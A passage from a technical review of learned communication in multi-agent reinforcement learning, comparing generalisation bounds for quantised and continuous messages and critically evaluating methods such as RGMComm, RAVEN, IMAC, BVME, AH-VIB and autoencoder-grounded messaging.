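- k labels one of the L^G possible messages. Continuous messages have no such list, so the proof covers the space of vectors with small balls of radius R/(2√n), and k labels a ball.
- φₖ equals φ when the message is k, or when the vector lies in ball k, and is 0 otherwise.
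- α is the largest size that φₖ can have.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails.
- ς̄ₖ is the fastest rate at which the score can change inside ball k, multiplied by the share of training samples in that ball.

The proof for quantised messages uses the fact that message k always gives the receiver the same input, and so always leads to the same score. The training average and the true average can differ only because k came up more or less often in the n samples than it does in the long run. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed frequency is wrong by t or more to 2 exp(−2nt²). The proof multiplies this bound by L^G to cover all L^G messages at once, and taking the logarithm produces the term G ln L.

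Without quantisation, the proof counts balls instead of messages, and there can be up to (4√(nm))^m of them. The score can also vary within a ball, which adds the last term, a smoothness term.

With n = 10,000 samples, δ = 0.05 and α = 1, Liu and colleagues' example of G = 15 and L = 30 gives G ln L = 51.0 and ln(2/δ) = 3.7, so the bound is √((51.0 + 3.7)/20,000), or about 0.052. For a continuous message of 64 numbers, m ln(4√(nm)) is 516.5, and the bound is about 0.161 plus a smoothness term of ς̄ₖR/100. Even without the smoothness term, the continuous system would need about 109,000 samples to reach 0.052, eleven times as many.

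G ln L is 0.69 times the number of bits in the message, so the theorem supports short messages in general, not vector quantisation in particular. Rounding each of the 64 numbers to 4 bits gives a 256-bit message and a bound of 0.095 without a codebook.

### How much the bounds prove

A small gap doesn't imply a high return. A sender with a vocabulary of one symbol has the lowest bound of all, 0.014, but can't tell its teammate anything. For models that reconstruct their input, Futami and Fujisawa (2025) state in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* that the loss on new data is at most the training loss plus the gap. A message limit therefore helps only if it narrows the gap by more than it raises the training loss. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation can restrict what a system can learn, and the 2022 paper recommends the tightest limit that still allows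 the lowest training error.

The theorems also assume independent samples from one fixed distribution, but the distribution shifts as agents learn. Each update changes where the agents go, and therefore what they see. It also changes the encoder, so the same observation produces a different h. The samples aren't independent either, because steps within an episode resemble each other. If 10,000 steps come from 200 episodes and the exit stays in place throughout each episode, the team has seen only 200 exit positions. With n = 200, the bounds rise to 0.37 for the 15-segment message and 0.99 for the continuous one. The quantised message still has the smaller bound, but neither bound guarantees much.

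Many teams train in simulators, which can generate as many episodes as available computing time allows. With ten million independent samples, the bounds would be 0.0017 and 0.0061, and the difference would hardly matter. The theory is therefore most relevant to teams that learn from little data, such as robots that train in the real world.

A fixed distribution also means that new samples come from the same situations as the training samples. The theorems are about unseen episodes in familiar buildings, so they can't support the argument that symbols help in new situations or with new partners. They also don't cover extra noise at test time. The smoothness term disappears because the receiver can't tell apart vectors with the same symbol, but noise can still push a vector across a border and change its symbol.

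The figure for continuous messages is also a worst case, because it assumes that the sender's vectors could lie anywhere within the radius R. In the four-room building, a sender that encodes only the exit's position would produce four distinct vectors, even if each contained 64 numbers. Four balls cover these vectors, so the bound falls to 0.016, the same as for a vocabulary of four symbols. Liu and colleagues note that such extra structure would tighten their bounds. How much quantisation improves the bound therefore depends on how widely the sender's vectors would spread without it.

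The theorems' most serious weakness is that they bound each message's contribution to the average error but not the total error over all messages, which a designer needs to know. A vocabulary of 30 symbols in 15 segments allows about 1.4 × 10²² messages. Almost none of them occur in 10,000 samples, and a typical message contributes far less than 0.052 to the average error anyway.

### When the encoder learns too

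The appendix of the 2021 paper has a partial answer to these objections. Its theorems bound the total gap, and they allow the encoder and the codebook to learn from the same samples as the receiver. For a task with two possible answers, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound with quantisation is roughly

C √((4L^G + 2Lm + 2ζ + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

plus a term that shrinks as n grows. C is the largest possible loss, Lm counts the numbers in the codebook, and ζ is the number of weights in the encoder. In the version without quantisation, (4√m)^m takes the place of L^G, the codebook term disappears, and there is a smoothness term that does not shrink with more samples.

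Liu and colleagues present this as a large gain, since the number of possible messages now grows exponentially with the number of segments rather than with the length of the vector. The table compares the two kinds of bound for n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a loss between 0 and 1. The last column isolates the effect of the message by using an intermediate result from the appendix that holds the encoder and codebook fixed.

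| Message | Bits | Bound for one message | Bound for the total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same symbol every time | 0 | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| One of 4 symbols | 2 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| One of 16 symbols | 4 | 0.018 | 0.071 |
| 15 segments, 30 codebook entries | 74 | 0.052 | About 2 billion |
| 64 continuous numbers | 2,048 | 0.161 plus smoothness | Over 10⁴⁶ plus smoothness |

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 10,000 samples, the bound exceeds 1 once there are more than about 3,600 possible messages, or just under 12 bits. The example Liu and colleagues use to promote quantised messages has far more possible messages than that. Its bound is much lower than the one for continuous messages, but both are above 1, so comparing them doesn't show which system has the smaller gap.

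For a very small vocabulary, the bound is informative, at least until the encoder starts learning. The term 2ζ then makes the bound uninformative once the encoder has about 5,000 weights, and two layers that each map 64 numbers to 64 numbers have 8,320. The same term appears with and without quantisation, so in this theory limiting the message does not stop the encoder from overfitting.

Suppose the sender in the four-room building has to recognise the exit in camera images. A large enough encoder could memorise all 10,000 training images, send the right symbol for each, and guess at random on new ones. Its messages would still have only two bits and its training error would be zero, but it would be wrong on 75% of new images.

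Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, take up this problem. Kawaguchi had co-written both of Liu and colleagues' papers. An earlier conjecture had linked the gap to the amount of information that a network's internal representation keeps about its input, but a counterexample showed that this fails when the encoder learns from the same data. Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that grows roughly as

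√((I(X; Z | Y) + I(φ; S)) / n)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. I(X; Z | Y) measures how much the representation Z reveals about the input X beyond what the correct answer Y already reveals. I(φ; S) measures how much the trained encoder φ (no longer the score from the earlier bounds) reveals about its training set S, and the memorising sender would score very badly on it.

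This is a better basis for the view that a limit helps, because it depends on how much irrelevant information the messages carry rather than on how many messages are possible. It also weakens the case for symbols in particular, since a two-bit message identifying the exit's room and a long vector that depends only on that room both carry no irrelevant information. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the bottleneck as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

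Futami and Fujisawa study the same problem in models with a codebook. Their bound doesn't depend on the decoder, the network that reads the symbols, even if the decoder and encoder train together. In one test on images of handwritten digits, adding about 74,000 weights to the decoder hardly changed the gap. For a team of agents, the nearest equivalent would be that a large receiving network does little harm and the sender's network needs the most care. But the result is about reconstructing inputs, and it assumes independent samples, whereas agents change their own data as they learn.

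### Letting the input set the size of the message

A fixed vocabulary has to suit every situation. An agent in an empty corridor has almost nothing to report, while an agent that sees three exits and a fire has a lot. If the designer makes the vocabulary large enough for the second agent's report, the bounds get worse for every message, including those from the first agent.

The 2022 paper therefore gives the agents a pool of N quantisers. Quantiser t has its own number of segments Gₜ, its own codebook of Lₜ entries, and a learned vector kₜ called a key. A small network f turns the sender's vector h into a query, and the system compares the query with every key. The probability of choosing quantiser t is

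πₜ = exp(kₜ · f(h)) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · f(h))

The system then uses Gumbel-softmax to pick one quantiser, which lets gradients pass through the choice. In a second version, the quantisers run in sequence from the most segments to the fewest, each taking the previous one's output as input, and the system chooses which quantiser's output to use.

Without some pressure to economise, the agents would have little reason to choose a small quantiser. The training loss therefore includes a penalty:

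Loss = Loss_task + a · Loss_quantisation + b · Gₜ ln Lₜ

Loss_quantisation contains the codebook and commitment losses, and the designer sets the weights a and b. Gₜ ln Lₜ increases eightfold, from 2.8 with one segment and 16 entries to 22.2 with four segments and 256 entries. These are the smallest and largest settings that Liu and colleagues used with agents.

The theorem for the pool has the same basis as the 2021 theorem and also covers one message at a time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error on new samples exceeds the training average by at most α(J₁ + J₂), where

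J₁ = Σₜ (nₜ/n) √((Gₜ ln Lₜ + ln(N/δ)) / 2n)

J₂ = √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here nₜ is the number of training samples that use quantiser t, and J₂ is zero if there is only one quantiser. J₁ is a weighted average, so it falls when most inputs use a small quantiser. J₂ comes from having a choice of quantisers, which adds uncertainty about how often new inputs will go to each one. Because J₂ grows with N, the pool can't grow without limit. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, J₂ is 0.030 for two quantisers, 0.043 for nine and 0.120 for a hundred.

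Even a pool of two quantisers may have a worse guarantee than a single large one. Suppose 90% of inputs use the smallest setting and 10% the largest. Then J₁ is 0.020 and the pool's total is 0.049, compared with 0.035 if every input uses the largest quantiser, although the pool sends far fewer bits on average. More samples would not change the order, because every term shrinks at the same rate. The pool has the better guarantee only if some inputs need much longer messages. If the rare inputs need 256 bits, the total is 0.055 for the pool and 0.095 for the single large quantiser.

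The published proof also overstates the pool's benefit, because it treats every quantiser as if it had seen all n samples, when quantiser t has seen only nₜ. Correcting this raises J₁ in the first example from 0.020 to 0.028 and the total to 0.058. In the 256-bit example, the corrected total is 0.077, still below 0.095.

Two details of the method fit poorly with the idea that tight limits are good in themselves. On some tasks, Liu and colleagues got better results by adding an unquantised option to the pool, which lets the system avoid the limit in exchange for a penalty. They set L to 10⁹ for this option when calculating the penalty, so an entire continuous vector, counted as a single segment, incurs a penalty of 20.7, slightly less than that for four segments with 256 entries.

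The system also tended to choose smaller quantisers for tasks where its predictions were worse. Liu and colleagues found this when they tested it inside single networks that predicted how objects would move in seven Atari games and a grid world. They suggest that training may have settled on too little capacity, or that hard tasks benefit from a stronger limit. A correlation across eight tasks can't separate these explanations. The system did choose larger quantisers when the vectors were hard to quantise accurately.

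In the multi-agent experiments, each agent broadcasts its full encoded observation, and every receiver combines the incoming vectors and then quantises the result. This saves no bandwidth between agents, so any improvement has to come from limiting what each receiver can use. Liu and colleagues tested the method on two cooperative games, but the comparison they describe is between adjustable and fixed quantisers, both of which limit the message.

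## The case that a message limit is a cost to be kept small

A team that can send long vectors can always act as if it had a small vocabulary. Suppose the sender in the four-room building may send 64 real numbers. It can put the exit's room number, 1 to 4, in the first position and zeros in the rest, and its teammate can ignore everything but the first position. A designer can number the symbols of any vocabulary this way, so every policy available under a tight limit is also available under a looser one. A limit therefore can't raise the best possible return.

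Suppose the teammate tries the building's four rooms one by one until it finds the exit. Without messages, it tries 2.5 rooms on average. With two symbols, each covering two rooms, the average falls to 1.5. With three symbols it is 1.25, and with four it is 1. More symbols don't reduce it further. On this view, the designer should find the number of bits beyond which nothing improves. If the channel can't carry that many, the designer should work out which distinctions the team can best do without.

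When communication has no cost, agents can do no better than to share all their observations. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that this still holds when every message costs the same, provided the team's combined observations reveal the full state. When longer messages cost more, agents may do better with a shorter message that is just as useful. For example, they might send only their distance from a known landmark instead of their coordinates.

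However, training may not find the best policy. Loosening the limit can leave a team further from its best possible return, because the agents have a larger space of codes to search. Whether this outweighs the benefit of longer messages depends on the task and the training method.

### How much return a finite vocabulary can lose

*RGMComm* (Chen, Lan and Joe-Wong, 2023) puts an upper bound on the loss from limiting messages. It treats choosing messages as a sorting problem, in which the sender puts its possible observations into groups and sends only the group's label. The receiver must then respond in the same way to every observation in a group. This causes no loss if the same response is best for all of them.

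Suppose the four rooms lie along a corridor, two to the left of the teammate and two to the right. The values of going (left, right) are (10, 8) if the exit is in either left-hand room and (8, 10) if it is in either right-hand room. One bit that encodes the side is enough for the teammate to choose the best action at this step. If the bit instead groups one left-hand room with one right-hand room, the action values average to (9, 9), and the teammate's expected return falls by 1.

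In the general case, each observation of the sender has a long list of action values, one for every combination of what the other agents might see and what the team might do. Chen and colleagues weight each value by how likely the others are to see that combination. They compare lists by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The bound is

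J(π*) − J(π, g) ≤ O(√ε · n · Q_max)

- J is the team's long-run average reward per step.
- π* is the best policy for agents that see everything, and π is the best policy for agents that see their own observations and receive labels.
- g is the rule that assigns observations to labels.
- ε is the average cosine distance between an observation's list and the average list of its group.
- n is the number of agents.
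- Q_max is the length of the longest list.

The proof splits each list into a part that points along the group's average and a part at right angles to it. The parts along the average add up to the average, which the receiver can act on, so any loss comes from the parts at right angles, whose length is at most Q_max √(2ε). The proof then replaces observations with labels one agent at a time, which introduces the factor n. In the corridor, the part of (10, 8) at right angles to (9, 9) is (1, −1), which has a length of 1.41, and the true loss was 1.

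In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent can make any of four observations but can send only one bit, which allows two messages. Grouping the observations by cosine distance gives an average reward of 38.78, less than 1% below the 39.14 achieved when both agents see everything.

Their algorithm trains a network to produce the labels, using action values from the critic. It also encourages groups of equal size. This isn't part of the bound and can work against it when some observations are much rarer than others. They tested the algorithm on a pursuit game with two, three and six predators and vocabularies of up to 32 labels. Reward rose with the number of labels, and two labels were nearly enough to match a policy trained with full observability.

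With more than four labels, the team did better than that fully informed policy. An agent that sees everything could work out the labels for itself, so the fully informed agents must not have reached their best possible policy, as expected from the reply to the argument from possibility. Chen and colleagues suggest that the labels gave agents a less noisy signal. But adding labels kept improving the results, and they did not test continuous messages trained on the same objective, so the result is better evidence for sorting observations by their value than for using a small vocabulary.

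### Grouping observations by what the receiver should do

The same message can call for different actions from different receivers. Suppose the exit is east or west of a crossing, and the teammate may arrive from the north or the south. An eastern exit is on the left for a teammate from the north and on the right for one from the south. If the correct turn has a value of 1 and the wrong turn −1, the values of left and right for an eastern exit are (1, −1) when the teammate comes from the north and (−1, 1) when it comes from the south. A western exit reverses both. Averaged over the two directions of arrival, both exits have the values (0, 0), so a method that compares these averages would give them the same symbol, and the teammate would have to guess.

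*RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing action values separately for each kind of situation the receiver may be in. It also subtracts the average from each set, because only the differences between actions affect the receiver's choice. The receiver doesn't transmit its situation but uses what it sees to interpret the symbol, so one symbol can mean "turn left" to one teammate and "turn right" to another.

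The version of RAVEN with a teacher first trains a network that has access to all agents' information. It sorts the sender's inputs into 12 types and the receiver's situations into 12 conditions, and records the average action values for each pair. It then tries all 611,501 ways to sort the 12 types into four groups and keeps the grouping that distorts the values least. The sender learns to produce the group labels, and Sun and colleagues then freeze the sender so that the symbols keep their meaning while the receivers learn.

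They also bound the loss, though only for a single decision:

loss ≤ 2ε_Q + s_Q √(|A| · R) + ε_rec + 2Bq

Here ε_Q is the teacher's error, s_Q is the scale of its values, |A| is the number of actions, and R is the average squared error that the symbols introduce into the receiver's values. ε_rec measures how far the receiver falls short of the best use of the symbol, B is the largest possible payoff, and q is the probability that the sender picks the wrong symbol. The choice of groups affects only R, so a team can choose its groups well and still do badly because of the other three terms.

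The version without a teacher uses a continuous message as its standard. During training, the receiver computes its action values twice, once from the four symbols and once from the sender's full internal vector. An extra loss pulls the first set of values towards the second.

The table shows results for two agents that each know only the other's goal. Higher returns are better. SLIM is Canesse and colleagues' system, and NDQ, CACOM and ExpoComm are other recent methods.

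| Method | Bits per message | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, receivers trained by the teacher | 0 | −19.27 |
| NDQ | 96 | −21.34 |
| SLIM | 2 | −18.81 |
| CACOM | 24, plus 8 for a request | −17.25 |
| ExpoComm | 2,048 | −14.98 |
| Learned four-symbol channel, same teacher | 2 | −14.49 |
| RAVEN without a teacher | 2 | −12.35 |
| RAVEN with a teacher | 2 | −9.59 |
| The teacher, which sees everything | – | −8.52 |

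Two bits closed about 90% of the gap between receivers without messages and the teacher. The 2,048-bit messages could have carried RAVEN's code many times over, so their return was lower because the methods failed to learn, not because the messages were too small. Sun and colleagues ran the outside methods with default settings and did not tune them for the task, which may explain part of the difference.

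When they grouped observations by averaged values instead, the team lost 83% of the gain from communication, in all ten training runs. They count RGMComm among the methods that average in this way, but Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't support that. RGMComm's list keeps a separate entry for each thing the teammate might see, so the eastern and western exits would have the lists (1, −1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1), which are as far apart as two lists can be. The 83% loss is therefore a result about averaging and doesn't measure how RGMComm would have done.

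RAVEN's advantage also depends on how much information the agents need to communicate. In tasks where one speaker names one of three target colours, four symbols are one more than it needs. RAVEN with a teacher, trained with one listener and used with more without retraining, scored between −7.70 and −7.92 with one to six listeners. In a ring of six agents, CACOM and ExpoComm did slightly better than RAVEN with a teacher.

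On the hardest of five StarCraft battles, the version without a teacher won 87.4% of games with two-bit messages. QMIX, a standard method that trains agents by combining their separate value estimates into one for the team, won 57.8% without messages. A version of ExpoComm with 4,096-bit messages won 94.5%. If these systems differed only in their messages, the first two bits would add about 30 points to the win rate and the other 4,094 about seven. They differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough estimate of how much the limit lowers the win rate.

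### Charging agents for the information they send

A designer can also leave the vocabulary unlimited and make information expensive. The method called IMAC, from *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, brought this idea, the information bottleneck, to learned messages. Each agent maximises

E[Q] − β · I(H; M)

where E[Q] is the expected return, H is everything the sender knows when it writes its message M, and I(H; M) is how much the message reveals about H. The designer chooses β, the price of information.

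Suppose that naming the exit's room takes two bits and raises the return by 10. With a penalty of β = 1 per bit, the sender names the room, because the gain of 10 exceeds the penalty of 2. The sender leaves out the colour of the walls at any β above zero, because sending it doesn't raise the return. At β = 6, the penalty for naming the room would be 12, so the sender would score higher by staying silent. A β that is too high therefore removes useful information as well as useless information.

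The agents can't compute I(H; M) directly, because that requires knowing how often every possible message occurs. IMAC instead uses the divergence between each message's distribution and a fixed bell curve, called the prior. This divergence is never smaller than I(H; M), so reducing it also limits the information. The prior's variance roughly sets how much information each number in a message can carry, and raising it from 1 to 10 adds about 1.7 bits per number.

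In the first set of experiments, agents had to spread out over several landmarks without colliding. IMAC learned faster than three methods built for limited bandwidth, and faster than a version of MADDPG, a standard method with a centralised critic, that allowed unrestricted messages. It kept its lead in teams of five and ten. A prior with variance 1 worked better than narrower or wider ones, and an intermediate β also worked best. The paper's explanation is that tight compression loses information, while loose compression lets through redundant detail that slows learning. The worse results with wider priors are a problem for the view that a message limit only ever hurts performance.

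In the second game, four predators chased two faster prey, and each method's predators played against every method's prey. IMAC's predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. Against the fifth, SchedNet's prey, they scored 22.7, while TarMAC's predators scored 32.5.

The paper also clipped messages at execution to simulate a narrower channel. It reports that IMAC coped better than MADDPG, but the scores are more mixed. Against MADDPG's clipped prey, one clipped version of IMAC's predators scored 38.9, while MADDPG's clipped predators scored 18.0. Against IMAC's unclipped prey, the same IMAC predators scored 10.0 and the MADDPG predators scored 22.4.

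The last experiments used two StarCraft battles, one with three marines on each side and one with eight. QMIX with IMAC started no better than QMIX with unlimited messages and ended ahead. But these battles are a weak test of communication, because Sun and colleagues' QMIX agents won 99.8% of games in the first and 98.8% in the second without any messages.

BVME, the method of Duan and colleagues, combines the same kind of penalty with a hard limit on message length. The losses they had found from simply shortening messages were larger when each agent communicated with only a few teammates. Existing systems shorten a message by multiplying it by a learned matrix, and they attribute the losses to the lack of anything that makes the matrix keep the important information.

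In BVME, each number in a message is a random draw with mean μ and variance σ². The penalty for that number is

½ ((σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²))

where σ₀² is the variance of the prior. A number with μ = 5 and σ = 1 incurs a penalty of 12.5 if σ₀ = 1 and about 1,297 if σ₀ = 0.1. Agents pay these amounts only for features that help the team enough to justify them. The table compares BVME with GACG, the system it extends, on two StarCraft battles.

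| Method | Message length, as a share of the observation | Win rate, 3s5z | Win rate, 8m_vs_9m |
|---|---|---|---|
| GACG | 30% | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| BVME | 10% | 86.8% | 78.3% |
| BVME | 7.5% | 87.3% | 80.2% |
| BVME | 5% | 91.6% | 84.1% |

BVME did best with the shortest messages. GACG did worse with shorter messages, so BVME's gain must come from its penalty rather than from the limit itself. BVME also beat GACG when both used long messages. At the intermediate lengths of 12.5% and 15%, BVME fell slightly behind GACG on the second battle. Duan and colleagues suggest that shortening alone was good enough at those lengths, so the penalty only hurt performance.

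The size of the gain also depends on tuning. Across nine combinations of σ₀ and the penalty weight, BVME's win rate on the second battle varied from 78.3% to 88.2%, a wider range than its lead over GACG. The best combination differed between the two battles. When every agent could receive messages from every other agent, BVME added nothing on the first battle and two points on the second.

The penalty doesn't reduce the number of bits sent either. BVME adds noise to messages only during training, and at execution each agent sends the exact mean, μ. If an observation has 82 numbers, a message 5% of that size has four numbers, or 128 bits at the usual 32 bits each, which is 64 times as long as a RAVEN message.

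### Learning how precise each message should be

Kapoor and colleagues charge agents for bits directly. Their agents round each number z to a multiple of a step size δ, and the training loss includes an estimate of how many bits the result takes:

log₂(2|z|/δ + 1)

With δ = 0.25, a value of 0 takes no bits, 0.5 takes 2.3 bits and 4 takes 5.0. An agent therefore saves bandwidth by producing smaller numbers for common or unimportant messages. In the grid-world experiment, which had six goals of unequal frequency, the code was longer than necessary because the agents minimised an upper bound on the length rather than the length itself, and could shorten a message only by shrinking its numbers. They also saw the rarest goal in only 52 episodes, compared with more than 25,000 for the most common.

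The same experiment shows when a limit starts to hurt performance. With almost no penalty, the pair used about 110 bits per episode and nearly always succeeded. A higher penalty cut this to 90 bits without reducing success, so the agents had dropped only redundant detail. At a much higher penalty, they also dropped useful information, using only a few bits and reaching the goal 55% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues then added this scheme to four existing systems and to a plain transformer, a general-purpose network with no special components for communication. They compared each with its original 32-bit version on a traffic junction, a pursuit game and simulated football, using two variants of each task. With the scheme, the four existing systems used 9 to 47 times less bandwidth, and the transformer about 5,000 to 180,000 times less.

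In 26 of the 30 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate included zero. The other four were two gains and two losses, one of which was a 9.7% drop for the transformer in the harder pursuit game. Chance alone would produce one or two intervals that exclude zero in 30 comparisons. The largest reported gain, 467% in football, is hard to trust because it falls outside its own confidence interval of 12% to 428%. Many of the intervals are also wide enough to include a large loss.

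The comparison with fixed rounding is more informative about how to limit messages. In the harder pursuit game, one of the systems, MAGIC, succeeded about two and a half times as often with learned precision as with fixed 4-bit numbers, at almost the same total bandwidth. But at the harder traffic junction, TarMAC succeeded 6.9% less often with learned precision than with 4-bit numbers.

The plain transformer usually offered one of the best trade-offs between success and bandwidth, and Kapoor and colleagues call this evidence for the "Bitter Lesson", the maxim that general methods with plenty of computation eventually beat designs built on human insight. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that a simple network can match specialised ones once it learns how precise its messages should be. They didn't vary the amount of computation, which is central to the maxim. Their scheme also includes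 a designed element, since sender and receiver must generate the same random numbers.

### Channels whose width varies

When the limit changes from one moment to the next, the sender doesn't know how much of its message will arrive. Vindbjerg and colleagues model this as a channel that delivers only the first k of a message's 32 numbers, so the order of the numbers matters. In the corridor example, a sender might use the first bit for the side of the corridor and the second for the room on that side. If only the first bit arrives, the teammate still knows which way to turn. If the first bit instead grouped one left-hand room with one right-hand room, the code would work just as well when both bits arrived, but the first bit alone wouldn't tell the teammate which side to go to.

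Their system, AH-VIB, generates the numbers one at a time, each based on those before it, so the beginning of a message never depends on the end. During training, it also cuts messages at random points and adds the loss

max(0, Q_full − Q_k)

where Q_full is the critic's estimate of the return with the whole message and Q_k is the estimate with only the first k numbers. The penalty is zero if the shortened message does as well as the full one. A third term is the same information penalty that IMAC uses.

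AH-VIB was tested in a simulation in which three agents had to map a grid and inspect three objects in it. All methods trained with channels that carried 30% of the message on average. When a quarter of each message arrived, AH-VIB's average return was −0.2, compared with −6.2 for a system that had IMAC's penalty but no ordering. The system without ordering scored −7.3 even with whole messages, so its low return wasn't just due to missing parts of the message. MADDPG without any penalty scored −1.1 with whole messages.

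AH-VIB's main advantage on narrow channels was that it rarely failed badly. When a tenth or a quarter of each message arrived, its returns varied less than those of every other method, including CommNet, which averages continuous messages. Vindbjerg and colleagues based this comparison on episodes resampled from three training runs, which can't show how much a fourth run would differ. AH-VIB lost its advantage when three quarters or more of each message arrived. CommNet was then more consistent and did slightly better, with a return of −0.1 against AH-VIB's −0.4 for whole messages.

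## The case that training matters more than message size

A team can fail even when its channel is wide enough, because its agents never learn to use it. In Foerster and colleagues' digit game, RIAL failed with the same message size that was enough for DIAL. When the channel corrupted messages, the one-bit methods that Vanneste and colleagues compared ranged from near-perfect play to guessing. On this view, many of the gains and losses attributed to bandwidth come from how the agents learned to communicate.

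### Why a useful code is hard to find

A symbol is useless until the sender uses it consistently and the receiver responds to it. Neither behavior increases reward on its own, so the agents have to discover both at about the same time. Researchers call this the joint exploration problem.

The worst outcome is a sender that picks symbols at random and a receiver that ignores them, since neither agent gains by changing alone. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) explains why this outcome is often stable, although even a slight pattern in the messages would give the receiver something to learn.

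Suppose the exit in the four-room building is in room A 40% of the time and in each of the other rooms 20% of the time, and the team earns its reward only if the teammate's first choice is right. Without messages, the teammate should always go to A. Now suppose the sender has partly learned a code, so that it sends the right symbol with probability p and each of the other three with probability (1 − p)/3. When symbol B arrives, room B is the better choice only if 0.2p > 0.4(1 − p)/3, which requires p > 0.4. A random sender has p = 0.25. When p is between 0.25 and 0.4, the teammate does best to ignore the messages, and as long as it ignores them, the sender gains nothing by raising p. Many algorithms also give agents a small bonus for random choices, to keep them exploring, and this pushes p back towards 0.25.

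A smaller vocabulary doesn't necessarily make the search easier. If each of the four rooms is assigned a symbol at random, all four get different symbols 9% of the time with a vocabulary of four and 67% of the time with a vocabulary of 16. Even with the larger vocabulary, the teammate has to learn only the four symbols in use.

### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's set-up, in which agents learn separately and no gradient passes between them, and added a term to each agent's loss. The sender's term rewards messages that depend on what the sender has seen:

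L = −E[λ H(π̄) − (H(m | x) − H_target)²]

- H is entropy.
- π̄ is the sender's average message distribution over all situations.
- H(m | x) is how uncertain the message m still is once the sender's history x is known.
- H_target is usually half the greatest possible entropy.
- λ is a weight that the designer sets.

With four symbols, the loss is lowest when the sender uses all four equally often overall, but its choice in any one situation is as uncertain as a pick between two equally likely symbols. Training went badly when the loss pushed this uncertainty to zero, probably because the gradient becomes infinite there.

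A second policy learns to predict the receiver's actions without seeing the messages. The receiver gets a larger bonus the more its action probabilities differ from that policy's, which rewards it for reacting to messages before they mean anything.

Neither term refers to the task, so a sender could satisfy its term by reporting something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most ways of reacting to messages are harmful. The terms only get agents to start using the channel, and the reward can then improve how they use it.

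They tested the terms on two tasks. In the first, the sender saw a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols, and the receiver saw another digit and had to name the sum of the two digits. In the second, Treasure Hunt, one agent could find the treasure at the end of one of four tunnels but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search. Each agent sent one of five symbols at each step. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which the agents learned to communicate, meaning that they clearly beat the best result without messages.

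| Added term | Digit sums | Treasure Hunt | Treasure Hunt, average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Sender's | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Receiver's | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Twenty symbols are twice as many as are needed to represent ten digits, so message size does not explain the 0% in the first row. An earlier proposal to give the sender a bonus for influencing the receiver did not help in either task.

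In Treasure Hunt, the added terms helped the agents find a code, but rarely the best one. Five symbols are enough to name four tunnels, but in a typical run the finder reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost one. The collector did respond to this code. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the messages with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the collector reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101.

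### Training messages to describe what the sender sees

The sender can also learn its messages without any reward. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) trained each sender as an autoencoder, which compressed the features of the sender's image into a short string of symbols and then tried to rebuild the features from the string. Copying gradients past the discrete step let the rebuilding error train the whole autoencoder. The reward trained only the receiving side, which had messages with a reasonably stable meaning from early in training.

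The experiments used three games. In the first, two agents each saw a photograph and had to name what category the other's photograph belonged to. In the second, two agents had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door first ended the episode with no reward. In the third, three agents searched a grid for a goal. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| How messages were trained | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Search (steps, lower is better) |
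|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Reward alone | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Reward and Eccles and colleagues' terms | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Lin and colleagues then used the reward to train another network to choose messages from the autoencoder's representation. Results got worse in the first two games and stayed about the same in the third. In these games, training the sender on reward did not help, even when it began with a good description of what it saw.

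These teams also coordinated without a shared codebook. Each agent trained its own autoencoder, so the same symbols could mean different things from different senders. But the teams had only two or three members, and a receiver in a larger team would have more private codes to learn.

An autoencoder trained to reconstruct its input keeps whatever helps it do that, whether or not the receiver needs it. This becomes a bigger problem as messages get shorter. If the wall colours in the four-room building vary more than anything else, a two-bit message trained this way may encode the colours and leave out the exit. A long message has room for both. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents report what they see indiscriminately, so this training needs more bandwidth than training that selects for useful information.

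### The noise that messages add to learning

Messages can also make learning less stable for the agent that receives them. An agent that learns by policy gradient estimates from each sampled step how to change its weights:

ĝ = Q(h, a, m) ∇log π(a | h)

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the return after action a, given the agent's history h and the messages m it has received. The gradient ∇log π(a | h) is the direction in which to change the weights to make action a more likely. If the other agents choose their symbols partly at random, the same h and a can occur with different messages, and so with different values of Q.

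Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, analysed systems in which only the critics receive messages, and only during training. They proved that the variance of the policy gradient estimate ĝ is at least as high as with a centralised critic, even if the messages contain everything the other agents know. The centralised critic's value equals the average of the decentralised critic's Q over the messages. Suppose that average is 10, but the messages make Q either 8 or 12 with equal probability. The average of Q² is then 104 instead of 100, which raises the variance by 4 times the squared length of ∇log π. The same result holds when noise corrupts the messages.

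Their remedy subtracts a baseline b(h, m) from Q. The baseline doesn't depend on the action, so the gradient stays the same on average. The one that removes the most variance is

b*(h, m) = E_a[Q(h, a, m) S] / E_a[S]

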